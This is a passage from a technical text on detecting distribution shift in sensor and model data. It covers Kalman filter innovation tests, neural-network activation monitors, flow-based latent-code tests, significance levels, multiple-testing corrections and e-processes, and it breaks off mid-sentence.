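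The table below summarizes these results for windows long enough to give both tests good power. The normality test's result depends only on the column. If the training data are normal, the case in the upper right cell can't occur.

| | Live readings normal | Live readings not normal |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | The normality test passes. The comparison with training passes. | The normality test raises a false alarm, as with the working valve. The comparison with training passes. |
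| Different distribution from training | The normality test passes and misses the shift, as with the thermometer and the jammed valve. The comparison with training raises an alarm. | The normality test raises an alarm. The comparison with training raises an alarm. |

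## Filter residuals, network activations and latent codes that should be normal

A normality test on raw readings can miss a three-degree rise in a thermometer's mean and flag a valve that works properly. Such tests are much easier to justify when applied to a quantity computed from the readings. With a good model of how the readings arise, an engineer can subtract the model's prediction from each reading. The remainder may follow a known normal distribution even when the readings themselves are not normally distributed.

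The valve from the previous section gives readings from N(−2, 1) in its lower position and N(2, 1) in its upper one. The controller records which position it ordered, so the engineer can subtract the expected mean from each reading. When the valve works, all the differences come from N(0, 1). If it jams in the upper position, the differences stay near 0 while the controller orders that position but jump to about 4 when it orders the lower one. A handful of readings would then be enough to detect the failure, which the normality test on raw readings missed.

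### Innovations of a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter makes the same kind of subtraction for quantities that change over time. It keeps an estimate of a system's state, such as the true temperature of the pump, and the variance of the estimate's error. At each step it predicts the next reading, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the innovation, ν, and uses ν to correct the estimate.

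Suppose the filter predicts 20 degrees, the error of this prediction has a variance P of 0.3, and the sensor's noise has a variance R of 0.2. The reading is 21, so the innovation is 1. Its predicted variance is S = P + R = 0.5. The filter then moves its estimate by a fraction K = P/S = 0.6 of the innovation, to 20.6. With several sensors, these quantities become vectors and matrices:

ν = z − Hx̂, S = HPHᵀ + R, K = PHᵀS⁻¹

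Here z is the list of readings, x̂ is the predicted state, and H converts a state into the readings it should produce.

Haydon and Brashar prove in *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations* that the innovations are normal with mean zero and covariance S, and white, meaning independent across time. The proof assumes a linear model with independent, normal noise of known covariance. The innovation is ν = He + v, where e is the error of the predicted state and v is the sensor noise. Both terms are normal with mean zero and independent of each other, so their sum is also normal with mean zero, and their covariances add up to S.

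Whiteness follows from the choice of K. After the correction, the remaining error is e − Kν. The system's dynamics, written as a matrix F, carry this error to the next step, where fresh noise unrelated to ν joins it. The covariance between the next innovation and the current one is therefore

HF(PHᵀ − KS)

which is zero because K = PHᵀS⁻¹. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. In practical terms, the filter has already used everything in the current reading that could help to predict the next one.

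Many real systems are not linear. An extended Kalman filter replaces the true equations with a linear approximation at each step, so its innovations are only approximately normal. *IMU-Free Body-Frame State Estimation with Sparse Scene Flow for Quadcopters* (2026) uses this kind of filter and relies on this approximation to justify its tests on the innovations.

### The chi-squared test

The usual test reduces each innovation to one number, νᵀS⁻¹ν, called the normalised innovation squared. If the model is right, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings at each step. Its mean is m and its variance is 2m.

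For example, if two sensors give ν = (2, 2) and S is the identity matrix, the statistic is 2² + 2² = 8, which exceeds the 5% limit of 5.99, so the test raises an alarm. The p-value is e^(−8/2), or 0.018, so the same innovation would pass at the 1% level, where the limit is 9.21. The result also depends on the correlation the filter expects. With an expected correlation of 0.5 between the two innovations, (2, 2) gives 5.33 and passes at 5%, while (2, −2) gives 16, because positively correlated errors are less likely to have opposite signs.

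The chi-squared test fixes the mean of the innovations at zero and their covariance at S, so it can detect the offsets and changes of spread that normality tests miss, though it is not strictly a normality test itself. An ordinary normality test on the standardised innovations adds only a check of their shape.

A single innovation reveals only large faults. To find small offsets, *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) averages M successive innovations into ē and computes Mēᵀ S⁻¹ē, which again follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. An offset of 0.3 standard deviations in one channel raises the expected value of the statistic by 0.09 for a single innovation and by 9 for an average of 100. To detect slow degradation, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a moving average of νᵀS⁻¹ν for each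 sensor. In its example, a camera in a rainstorm fails the test intermittently while the radar passes consistently.

### Which faults change the mean, the covariance or the whiteness

The approach goes back to *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems* (Mehra and Peschon, 1971), which tests whether the standardised innovations are white, have zero mean and have an identity covariance matrix. For N innovations, about 95% of the autocorrelations should lie within ±1.96/√N, and so should the mean of each channel in 95% of windows. The whiteness test comes first because the mean and covariance tests assume independent innovations.

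A constant offset in a sensor shifts the mean of the innovations, though sometimes only briefly. If a single thermometer measures the pump and the filter's model lets the temperature vary freely, the estimate soon settles at the wrong temperature, and the innovations look as they did before the fault. A second thermometer without the offset would keep the disagreement between the two sensors visible in the innovations.

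A noisier sensor increases the covariance, and the innovations are no longer white. K is now too large for the noise, so the filter moves too far towards each reading and has to correct at the next, which tends to give neighbouring innovations opposite signs. The covariance also increases if the true temperature starts to vary more than the model allows for, but K is then too small. The filter lags behind the temperature, so neighbouring innovations tend to have the same sign.

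A change in the system's parameters, such as a pump that heats up more for the same power, has a less regular effect. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows that such a fault adds a term to the innovation that depends on past inputs. The innovation's mean therefore changes with the inputs, so the same fault can be easy to detect under one pattern of inputs and hard under another.

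The standard tests can also miss errors that affect several channels together. Haydon and Brashar simulated pairs of standardised innovations with a correlation of 0.5 where the filter expected none. Over 100,000 runs, a test on single innovations and a test on the sum of squares over 100 steps each detected the problem less than 2% of the time. Neither the variance of each channel nor the expected sum of squares had changed. Haydon and Brashar instead compared the whole sample covariance matrix Ŝ of L standardised innovations with the identity matrix. After rearrangement, their statistic is

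L(tr Ŝ − ln det Ŝ − m)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal elements and det is the determinant. With 100 pairs and a sample correlation of 0.5, it comes to about 28.8, compared with a 5% limit of 7.8. This test detected the correlation in 99% of runs.

The alarm limit also has to be right. In *Testing the Covariance Matrix of the Innovation Sequence*, Hajiyev simulated an F-16 with nine measurements and made one gyroscope noisier at step 30. A test on the sum of all elements of the covariance matrix raised an alarm at step 95, about two seconds after the fault. A test on the largest eigenvalue, which measures variation in the direction of greatest spread, raised one at step 44. The limit for the second test, 31.4, is valid only for a direction chosen beforehand. For nine channels and a window of 20, the largest eigenvalue averages about 45 even without a fault. The fault-free simulation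 stayed below 31.4, so its innovations probably varied less than the theory assumes, and we can learn little about false alarms from comparing the detection times.

### A filter whose own assumptions are wrong

On real data, the normal assumption can fail even when the sensor is accurate enough. *An Innovations Approach to Fault Detection in Sensor Networks* (dos Reis, Garrett and Costa, 2013) added the Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises tests to Mehra and Peschon's method and applied it to a temperature sensor on a bridge. The sensor took 500 readings a second, and the filter produced about 100,000 innovations. Of these, 0.22% lay more than three standard deviations from zero, close to the 0.27% expected from a normal distribution, so a check for outliers found nothing unusual.

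The innovations failed every normality test by a wide margin. With the filter's own mean and variance, the Anderson–Darling statistic was 3,705, against a critical value of 2.492. With the mean and variance estimated from the innovations, it was 113, against 0.787. Most of the first statistic therefore came from the filter predicting the wrong mean or variance, but the shape of the distribution was not normal either. Simulated normal data of the same size passed every test.

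The innovations were not white. Their autocorrelation repeated every 20 milliseconds, and the spectrum had peaks at 50, 150 and 250 hertz, which dos Reis and colleagues attributed to a nearby railway power line and poor grounding. The test correctly showed that the filter's assumption of white noise was false, but the interference was smaller than the sensor's stated accuracy, so it made no practical difference to the temperature readings. Using the test as a precondition check on a model that uses those readings would have withheld the model's output unnecessarily. The autocorrelation was more useful than the normality tests in finding the cause.

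When the disturbances are correlated in time or not normal, *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* recommends setting the alarm limit from data or removing the correlation first. This restores the intended false-alarm rate, but the innovations of a poor filter vary more, so a fault has to be larger to be detected.

A wrong model can also make the test too lenient by overestimating S, so that large innovations look normal. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses one form of this problem by suspending new fault declarations when the filter's uncertainty exceeds a limit. A precondition check would need the same rule, because passing the test is weak evidence of normality at such times. Some filters also respond to large innovations by increasing R for the sensor concerned, one of the remedies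 in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. This usefully reduces the sensor's influence on the estimate, but it also brings the test statistic back within its limits while the sensor is still faulty.

Rejecting outliers before testing has a similar effect. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the innovations that pass a limit no longer follow the original distribution. With two sensors and the 5% limit of 5.99, the average of νᵀS⁻¹ν falls from 2 to about 1.68 among the accepted readings, even if the filter is perfect. An engineer who compares that average with 2 would wrongly conclude that the filter overestimates its uncertainty.

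### Prediction errors of a neural network

When no equations describe the system, a neural network can make the predictions. In *Real-time detection of uncalibrated sensors using Neural Networks*, Muñoz-Molina, Cazorla-Piñar and colleagues (2021) used one to monitor sensors in the clean rooms of a drug factory. They trained it on a year of minute-by-minute readings from 17 temperature, 17 humidity and 24 pressure sensors. For each type of sensor, the network received the average reading over all rooms and predicted what each sensor should report.

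They then fitted distributions to the training errors, and report that the absolute mean error fitted a normal distribution and the mean squared error an exponential one. They do not name the goodness-of-fit tests or give p-values. The two fits are hard to reconcile, because the square of a normal error with mean zero follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is not exponential. The normal assumption may be a fair approximation, but the published evidence does not show that it is.

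The monitor hardly depends on the errors being normal. It uses the normal distribution to set a confidence interval for each sensor's error, then computes the fraction of readings outside the interval over a day. It raises an alarm only when this fraction stays above a threshold, 0.8 on average, for about two weeks. Even if the interval covered 80% of ordinary errors instead of the intended 95%, the fraction would normally stay near 0.2.

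Muñoz-Molina and colleagues added artificial drifts to the test data, and the monitor detected all of them. In 16 of 17 rooms, it detected temperature drifts by the time they reached 0.25 degrees, half the factory's tolerance. In 14 of 17 rooms, it detected humidity drifts of 2 percentage points, below the tolerance of 3. It detected pressure drifts within the tolerance of 0.5 pascals in only 6 of 20 rooms, and in the worst case the drift had to reach about 1.5 pascals before the monitor detected it.

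The monitor did not detect an identical offset added to every sensor, because the network compares each sensor with the others and a change they all share leaves the errors unchanged. A more accurate network was not always a better monitor. A version that also received each sensor's own readings gave better results in most rooms, but in two of them it learned to copy its input to its output, so the prediction followed the drifting sensor and the error stayed small.

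### Activations inside the network

The monitors described so far need a second model to predict the readings. Another approach examines the network being protected. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, for every input, and a monitor can record which activations are usual in training.

*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) fits a normal distribution to each neuron's activations for each class of image. At runtime, the monitor counts how many neurons have activations within two standard deviations of their mean for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if the count is too low. It scores each input separately rather than testing a window of inputs, and it ignores correlations between neurons.

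The networks were trained on some of the classes in a dataset, and the remaining classes were treated as unfamiliar. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a monitor on the fifth layer detected 44.6% of unfamiliar digits, and one on the eighth and last layer detected 73.5%. Monitoring layers five to eight together detected 80.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The false-alarm rate here is the share of alarms that were false, which is different from the significance level of a test.

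Hashemi and colleagues checked the assumption that activations are normal by plotting histograms of the activations of one randomly chosen neuron in each of three layers on four datasets. Some of the 12 histograms matched the normal curve well and others did not. They concluded that the activations were roughly normal, or at least closer to normal than to uniform, but ran no formal test. Because they set the minimum count from data, a poor fit would mainly reduce the monitor's power.

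The follow-up paper by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, suggests that one normal distribution per neuron was too simple. They divided the activation vectors of each class into clusters, then fitted a normal distribution to each neuron within each cluster. They set the threshold so that 90% of correctly classified images passed, and measured how often the monitor raised an alarm on images the network misclassified.

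| Images that the network got wrong | One distribution per neuron | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Object photographs, ordinary | 5.2% | 21.7% |
| Object photographs, changed contrast | 12.0% | 32.4% |
| Object photographs, random dots added | 1.6% | 26.2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 21.7% | 49.9% |
| Traffic signs, changed contrast | 87.9% | 97.3% |

The monitor without clusters raised alarms on 10% of the photographs that the network classified correctly but only 5.2% of those it misclassified, which is worse than chance. Clustering helped, but the monitor still missed nearly four in five errors on ordinary photographs. Monitoring the values before each neuron's activation function also worked much better than monitoring those after it. The best monitor of the last hidden layer detected 21.7% of errors on ordinary photographs with the earlier values and 1.6% with the later ones. A likely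 reason is that the activation function replaces every negative value with zero, which leaves a spike that no normal distribution can fit.

Other monitors fit one joint normal distribution to a whole layer and measure an input's distance from its centre. This accounts for correlations but needs a lot of data. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated exactly normal data with 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training samples, roughly as in a common image network. New samples from the same distribution lay much further from the fitted centre than the training samples. In theory, the average squared distance is about 2,000 for the training samples and 3,340 for new ones, so a limit from the chi-squared table would reject almost every new sample. A limit set from new samples avoids these false alarms, but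 Maciejewski and colleagues found that it also makes small shifts undetectable.

### Latent codes and Signal in the Noise

Filter innovations are normal if the noise is normal, but network activations are normal only by chance. A generative model can produce latent codes that are more reliably normal, because it is trained to turn data from any distribution into normal noise. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) presents a test based on this property.

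One approach uses a continuous normalising flow, a network that gradually moves a point from random noise to a realistic image. In training, the computer draws a noise vector Z from a standard normal distribution, pairs it with a training image X and picks a point on the straight line between them. The network learns to predict the direction X − Z from that point. Following the predicted directions forwards turns noise into an image, and following them backwards turns an image into a vector of the same size, called its latent code.

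If the flow is perfect and the image comes from the training distribution, the elements of the code are independent draws from N(0, 1). The code for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 elements, so a single image provides a large sample. The method, Signal in the Noise, then proceeds in three steps.

First, an Anderson–Darling test compares the elements with N(0, 1), keeping the mean and variance fixed at 0 and 1.

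The Anderson–Darling test ignores the order of the elements, so the second step tests their independence. It calculates the power spectrum of the code, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, and divides the standard deviation of the power values by their mean. The power values of independent normal elements follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio is close to 1. Repeating patterns concentrate the power at a few frequencies and increase the ratio.

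The third step combines the two statistics into one score. For each statistic, the computer finds the fraction of calibration images, held out from the training data, that have a lower value. The score is the larger of the two fractions. If the statistics were independent, an alarm threshold of 0.95 would falsely flag nearly 10% of familiar images, because each fraction has a 5% chance of exceeding it. The computer therefore uses a second group of calibration images to choose the threshold for the score.

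Bomatter and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the intended rate, α, as the calibration set grows. They held out 5,000 calibration images from one of their datasets. With that many images and α at 5%, their bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is below about 20%. The rates they measured were much closer to α.

### Results on images

CIFAR-10 contains photographs of objects and animals, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains photographs of faces. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

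| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Log-likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | House numbers | 10.5% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 94.6% |
| Objects | Faces | 49.6% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| House numbers | Objects | 98.0% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| House numbers | Faces | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Faces | Objects | 72.8% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
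| Faces | House numbers | 17.9% | 65.6% | 77.6% | 98.6% |

Log-likelihood is the log of the probability density that a flow assigns to an image. It does far worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images when they are simpler than the training images. This is partly because the point with the highest density need not resemble a typical sample. For example, an all-zero latent code has the highest possible density under a standard normal distribution, but almost all random codes with 3,072 elements lie about 55 units from zero. The Anderson–Darling test would reject the hypothesis that the elements of the all-zero code came from a standard normal distribution.

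Typicality, a method from 2019, raises an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high or low. DoSE, from 2021, combines the likelihood with the density of the latent code and how much the normalizing flow stretches or compresses the space around the image. A 2022 method by Jiang, Sun and Yu tested the fit of latent codes to a normal distribution, but only for groups of inputs.

Signal in the Noise had the best result in five of the six comparisons and was within 0.3 points of the best in the sixth. Its weakest result was on faces after training on objects, where it ranked about one pair in three wrongly. Bomatter and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of artificial damage to the object photographs. Signal in the Noise averaged 85% on these, compared with 78% for DoSE, but scored only 60% on changed contrast. That is discouraging for sensor monitoring, because reduced contrast in an image is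 much like an accelerometer losing sensitivity.

All of these experiments used images, and the paper includes no vibration signals or other sensor streams. A flow could in principle map a one-second window from the pump to a code of 42,000 elements, but a flow that works on photographs may not work on sensor data.

### What a poorly fitted flow changes

A Kalman filter with a wrong model raises too many false alarms if its threshold comes from a chi-squared table. Signal in the Noise avoids this by setting its threshold from calibration images that pass through the same imperfect flow as the live ones. If the flow leaves the codes of familiar images slightly non-normal, the threshold rises to allow for it. This reduces the test's power, since the code of an unfamiliar image must then be even further from normal to be detected.

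The calibration controls the average false-alarm rate but not the rate for each kind of input. Bomatter and colleagues found that their flow could not turn large areas of constant background into normal noise, even in images from the training distribution. The Anderson–Darling test gave these images some of the highest scores. If a flow trained on sensor data has the same problem with long flat stretches, most false alarms could come from periods when the machine is idle.

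The tests can also miss unfamiliar inputs when the flow is imperfect. Flows sometimes turn ordinary noise into images unlike anything in the training data. Running the flow backwards on such an image recovers that noise, so the image's code would pass both tests.

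## Choosing significance levels, window lengths and corrections for repeated tests

Most of the critical values so far have been for a significance level of 5%, the usual choice in published tables and simulations. The custom dates from the 1920s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended 5% as a convenient limit because it corresponds to roughly two standard deviations of a normal distribution. Fisher was thinking of single experiments, whose results a scientist would weigh and then try to repeat. A monitor may run thousands of tests a day, and each alarm withholds an output or calls out a technician, so its designer needs to start with the number of false alarms people can tolerate and calculate α from that.

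### From a significance level to alarms per hour

If the data distribution hasn't changed, N tests at significance level α raise αN false alarms on average. The pump's check runs once a second, or 3,600 times an hour, so it raises 180 false alarms an hour at the 5% level and 36 at the 1% level. Suppose the plant can accept one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or about one every six weeks. The monitor runs 3.6 million tests in that time, so α has to be 1/3,600,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

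Slower monitors have the same problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a daily check at the 5% level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. The average is about 18 false alarms per year.

When real shifts are rare, most alarms at the 5% significance level are false. Suppose one window in 10,000 comes from a shifted distribution and the test detects 90% of these shifted windows. A million windows then produce 90 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so a technician who checks every alarm finds a real shift about once in 560 visits. At a significance level of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, the same million windows would produce less than one false alarm on average.

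In other settings, a 5% significance level may be too strict. If a plant tests its sensors once each morning, a false alarm might take up ten minutes of an engineer's time, while a missed distribution shift might lose the plant a whole day's production. A level of 20% could then be sensible.

Many monitors slide the window forward by less than its length, so successive windows share readings. The average number of false alarms in N tests at level α is still αN, but they cluster into fewer separate episodes. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) describes a procedure that runs 81 tests at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸¹, or 98.4%. With overlapping windows, the probability is lower but still far above 5%.

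### How long a window has to be

Lowering α without changing anything else reduces power, so a stricter test needs a longer window. The test for a change of mean shows how much longer. Take n independent readings with known standard deviation σ, and suppose that their mean shifts by δσ. The window's average varies by σ/√n from one window to the next. The statistic Z = √n(x̄ − μ₀)/σ therefore has a variance of 1, and the shift moves its mean from 0 to δ√n. The test raises an alarm when Z is further from zero than the critical value z. The power is very nearly

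Φ(δ√n − z)

For this to be 90%, δ√n − z has to equal 1.282, so

n = ((z + 1.282)/δ)²

For a shift of half a standard deviation, δ is 0.5. The required window is about 42 readings at the 5% level, where z is 1.960, and about 165 readings at the 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ level, where z is 5.138. The table assumes one test a second.

| Significance level | False alarms per hour | Average time between false alarms | Readings needed |
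|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 20 seconds | 42 |
| 1% | 36 | 100 seconds | 60 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 17 minutes | 84 |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 1,000 hours | 165 |

From the first row to the last, false alarms become 180,000 times rarer, while the window becomes only four times as long. The size of the shift affects window length much more, because halving the shift quadruples the number of readings needed. At the strictest level, detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 4,100 readings. Tests designed to detect any kind of change also need more readings than a test for the mean. For the half-standard-deviation shift, the gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.197, and the 5% critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test falls to that level only at about 47 readings. Even then, it misses the shift more often than the test for the mean does.

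A longer window delays detection. The pump's accelerometer produces 165 readings in four milliseconds, so the delay would not matter if those readings were independent. A sensor that reports ten times a second needs 16.5 seconds to fill a 165-reading window with readings from after the shift, compared with 4.2 seconds for a 42-reading window. Until the window fills, older readings dilute the change.

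Testing less often allows a less strict α, but it does not detect a shift sooner. Suppose a sensor reports once a second and the monitor tests back-to-back windows instead of sliding the window forward each second. Windows of 118 readings are then enough for one false alarm in 1,000 hours, because the monitor runs only about 30,500 tests in that time and α can rise to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. But if the shift begins just after a window opens, the monitor waits almost 236 seconds for a complete window of shifted readings. With a sliding window of 165 readings, the wait is always 165 seconds.

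Engineers often reduce false alarms by requiring several failures in a row. Three independent windows in a row fail with probability α³, so each test could use a level of about 0.65%. Detecting the half-standard-deviation shift in all three windows with 90% probability would take about 82 readings per window, or nearly 250 in total. A single window needs only 165 readings for the same false-alarm and detection probabilities, so it detects the shift sooner.

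### Several channels at once

If a monitor tests 20 independent channels at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm on each run is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each channel is tested at the 0.25% level. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-alarm probability stays at or below 5% even if the channels depend on each other.

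With a window of 42 readings, the correction reduces the power to detect the half-standard-deviation shift in one channel from 90% to 59%. Restoring 90% power takes a window of about 74 readings. The correction lengthens the window proportionally less when α is already strict. With α set to give one false alarm in 1,000 hours, going from one channel to 20 lengthens the window from 165 readings to about 194.

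A less severe correction controls the false discovery rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) defines this rate for outlier detection as the expected proportion of reported outliers that are ordinary points. For a machine, it is the expected proportion of flagged channels that have not changed. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k channels.

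With 20 channels and α at 5%, Benjamini–Hochberg compares the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009 and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags one channel and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. If half the channels have shifted by half a standard deviation, Benjamini–Hochberg detects each shifted channel about 80% of the time in a window of 42, compared with 59% for Bonferroni. If only one channel has shifted, Benjamini–Hochberg has hardly any advantage.

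The choice between the two corrections depends on what the alarm is for. A technician looking for faulty sensors can accept a few wrong ones on the list. A precondition check only has to detect whether any channel has changed. When none has, flagging even one channel is a false alarm, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of a false alarm, and both corrections hold it at 5% for independent channels.

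### Thirty days of monitoring

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tried the Bonferroni correction on the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, a monitor compared a new batch of records with a fixed reference set. Some runs had no drift, and in others Singh shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years over ten days. Singh ran every setting with five random seeds.

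Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and a bar chart shows the same, but in the appendix tables the standard and corrected versions have identical results at every batch size from 50 to 500. With 200 records, for example, both average 0.20 alarm days out of 30. The results are also identical for maximum mean discrepancy and for a third test, least-squares density difference. Singh also misstates the corrected significance level, giving 0.05/14 as about 0.007 when it is 0.0036. The value 0.007 would be right for seven features.

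The false-alarm rates are also surprisingly low. A single exact test at the 5% level would raise alarms on 1.5 days in 30, and 14 independent tests would raise them on about 15. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov rows average 0.22 days in 30 across all batch sizes. An overall level of 0.007 would give 0.21, so both rows may have come from runs at the corrected level, but this is only a guess. The table of detection rates lists only the standard tests, so no figures support the paper's statement that the correction reduced sensitivity. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for or against the correction.

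Singh tested the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. The index divides the reference data into bins, here ten, and sums (p − q) ln(p/q) over them, where p and q are the fractions of live and reference data in each bin. Users raise an alarm when the index exceeds a fixed threshold, here 0.2. Without drift, this rule raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12.2 days with 150, on 1.6 with 200 and on none with 300 or more. For unchanged data, the index of one feature averages roughly 9/n in a batch of n records, which is 0.18 when n is 50. A fixed threshold therefore gives a different significance level at each batch size, and a designer who shortens the window has to raise the threshold to keep the same significance level.

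### Repeated looks at growing data

A monitor can keep adding readings and repeat the test on everything collected since it started, instead of starting a new window each time. This makes small, lasting shifts easier to detect, but each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. For a test of the mean at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two equally spaced tests and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

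Alpha spending treats α as a budget for the monitor's whole life. The test at look t uses its own level αₜ, and the levels add up to α, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Hao and Chan (2026), in *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings*, use

αₜ = 6α/(πt)²

which works because the sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6. With α at 5%, the first look gets 3% and the hundredth gets 0.0003%. By the 10,000th reading the level is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of 0.034 to raise an alarm instead of the usual 0.014. Looking only at every tenth reading leaves more of the budget for each look.

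Setting αₜ, the significance level for the t-th test, to α/t resembles a Bonferroni correction but is not valid when the number of tests has no limit, because the levels add up to α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without bound.

### E-processes and the 1/α rule

An e-process measures the accumulated evidence that the distribution has changed, and an engineer can check it after every reading. It resembles the capital of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on a change. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected capital on stopping is at most one, whatever the stopping rule.

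Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. If that happens with probability P, the expected capital is at least P × 1/α. This cannot exceed one, so P is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. Raising an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most α, however often the operator checks. The threshold is 20 for α = 5% and 100 for α = 1%.

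Suppose a thermometer's standardised readings z come from N(0, 1), and the engineer wants to detect a rise in the mean to 0.5. After each reading, the monitor multiplies its capital by the ratio of the reading's probability density under the raised mean to its density under N(0, 1), which is e^(0.5z − 0.125). A reading of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.45 and a reading of −1 by 0.54. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1.

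After a shift, the logarithm of the capital grows per reading, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses this to estimate the detection time as ln(1/α) divided by the divergence. With α at 1% and a divergence of 0.05 per reading, the estimate is about 92 readings. The thermometer's divergence is 0.125, so its estimate at the 5% level is about 24 readings. These estimates assume that the monitor bets on the right shift and that the shift is present from the start.

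A later shift is harder to detect because the capital shrinks until the shift occurs. To address this, Farran divides the starting capital among gamblers who begin at different times. The one who begins at reading τ gets 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of a unit, and these shares add up to one. If the thermometer's mean rises at the 1,000th reading, the gambler who starts then has to multiply their share by about 20 million to reach the threshold of 20, which takes about 135 readings instead of 24.

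Farran's own monitor works without advance knowledge of the shift. It ranks each new value among all earlier ones and bets on ranks that have come up often. On a simulated benchmark, it detected shifts about as often as the best existing methods, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the input space.

### What repeated testing does in simulation

Hao and Chan compared these methods in simulations where the null hypothesis was true, so every alarm was false. They used three training distributions (normal, uniform and one other description of the uniform case) and ran each setting 2,000 times at a nominal 5% significance level.

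 The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one false alarm.

| Method | Within 2,500 readings | Within 5,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov at 5% after every reading | 60.4–62.6 | 64.3–66.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov at α/t | 7.1–8.2 | 7.1–8.3 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov with alpha spending, every reading | 1.4–1.5 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov with alpha spending, every tenth reading | 3.6–4.0 | 3.6–4.0 |
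| Hao and Chan's e-processes | 2.1–4.7 | 2.1–4.8 |

The uncorrected test rejected a true null hypothesis in about 60% to 66% of runs, while the e-processes did so in fewer than 5%. Alpha spending also kept false alarms below 5%, but it had low power.

Hao and Chan's e-processes, which they also applied to recorded gas-sensor data, use the gaps between readings after the probability integral transform. The simplest version bets on whether the next value will land in the widest gap so far. If that gap has width 0.10, the next value from an unchanged stream lands in it with probability 0.10, because the transformed readings are uniform. A monitor that estimates the probability at 0.05 multiplies its capital by 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 after a hit and by 0.95/0.90 = 1.06 after a miss. For an unchanged stream, the average factor is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1.06, which is 1 apart from rounding. If the live distribution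 rarely produces values in that gap, misses accumulate and the capital grows.

This version was best at detecting a narrow range of values that had become rare. Versions that combine many gaps did better on broad changes, such as heavier tails. In a separate experiment with heavy-tailed data, all the versions raised correct alarms much earlier than the corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests.

*Who Drifted* (2026) found a similar contrast on streams of scores from language-model evaluations. A rolling test of the mean raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another, compared with 3% for an e-process.

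*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) estimates that valid repeated testing takes 20% longer to detect a shift than invalid repeated testing, but one of the paper's figures shows delays 1.8 to 2.6 times as long for clear shifts.

### Monitors that restart after an alarm

An e-process limits the probability of one false alarm over unlimited time, but a plant usually investigates an alarm and then resets the monitor. Each restart adds a further false-alarm probability of up to α. To keep the lifetime probability below a fixed limit, Oda recommends dividing that limit among the restarts, with the level for the rth restart proportional to 1/r². The level therefore shrinks with each restart, and after several alarms the monitor becomes very hard to trigger.

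For most machines it makes more sense to limit how often false alarms occur. The average run length is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process at every reading and add them all up. Raising an alarm when the total reaches 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. For the thermometer, the update is

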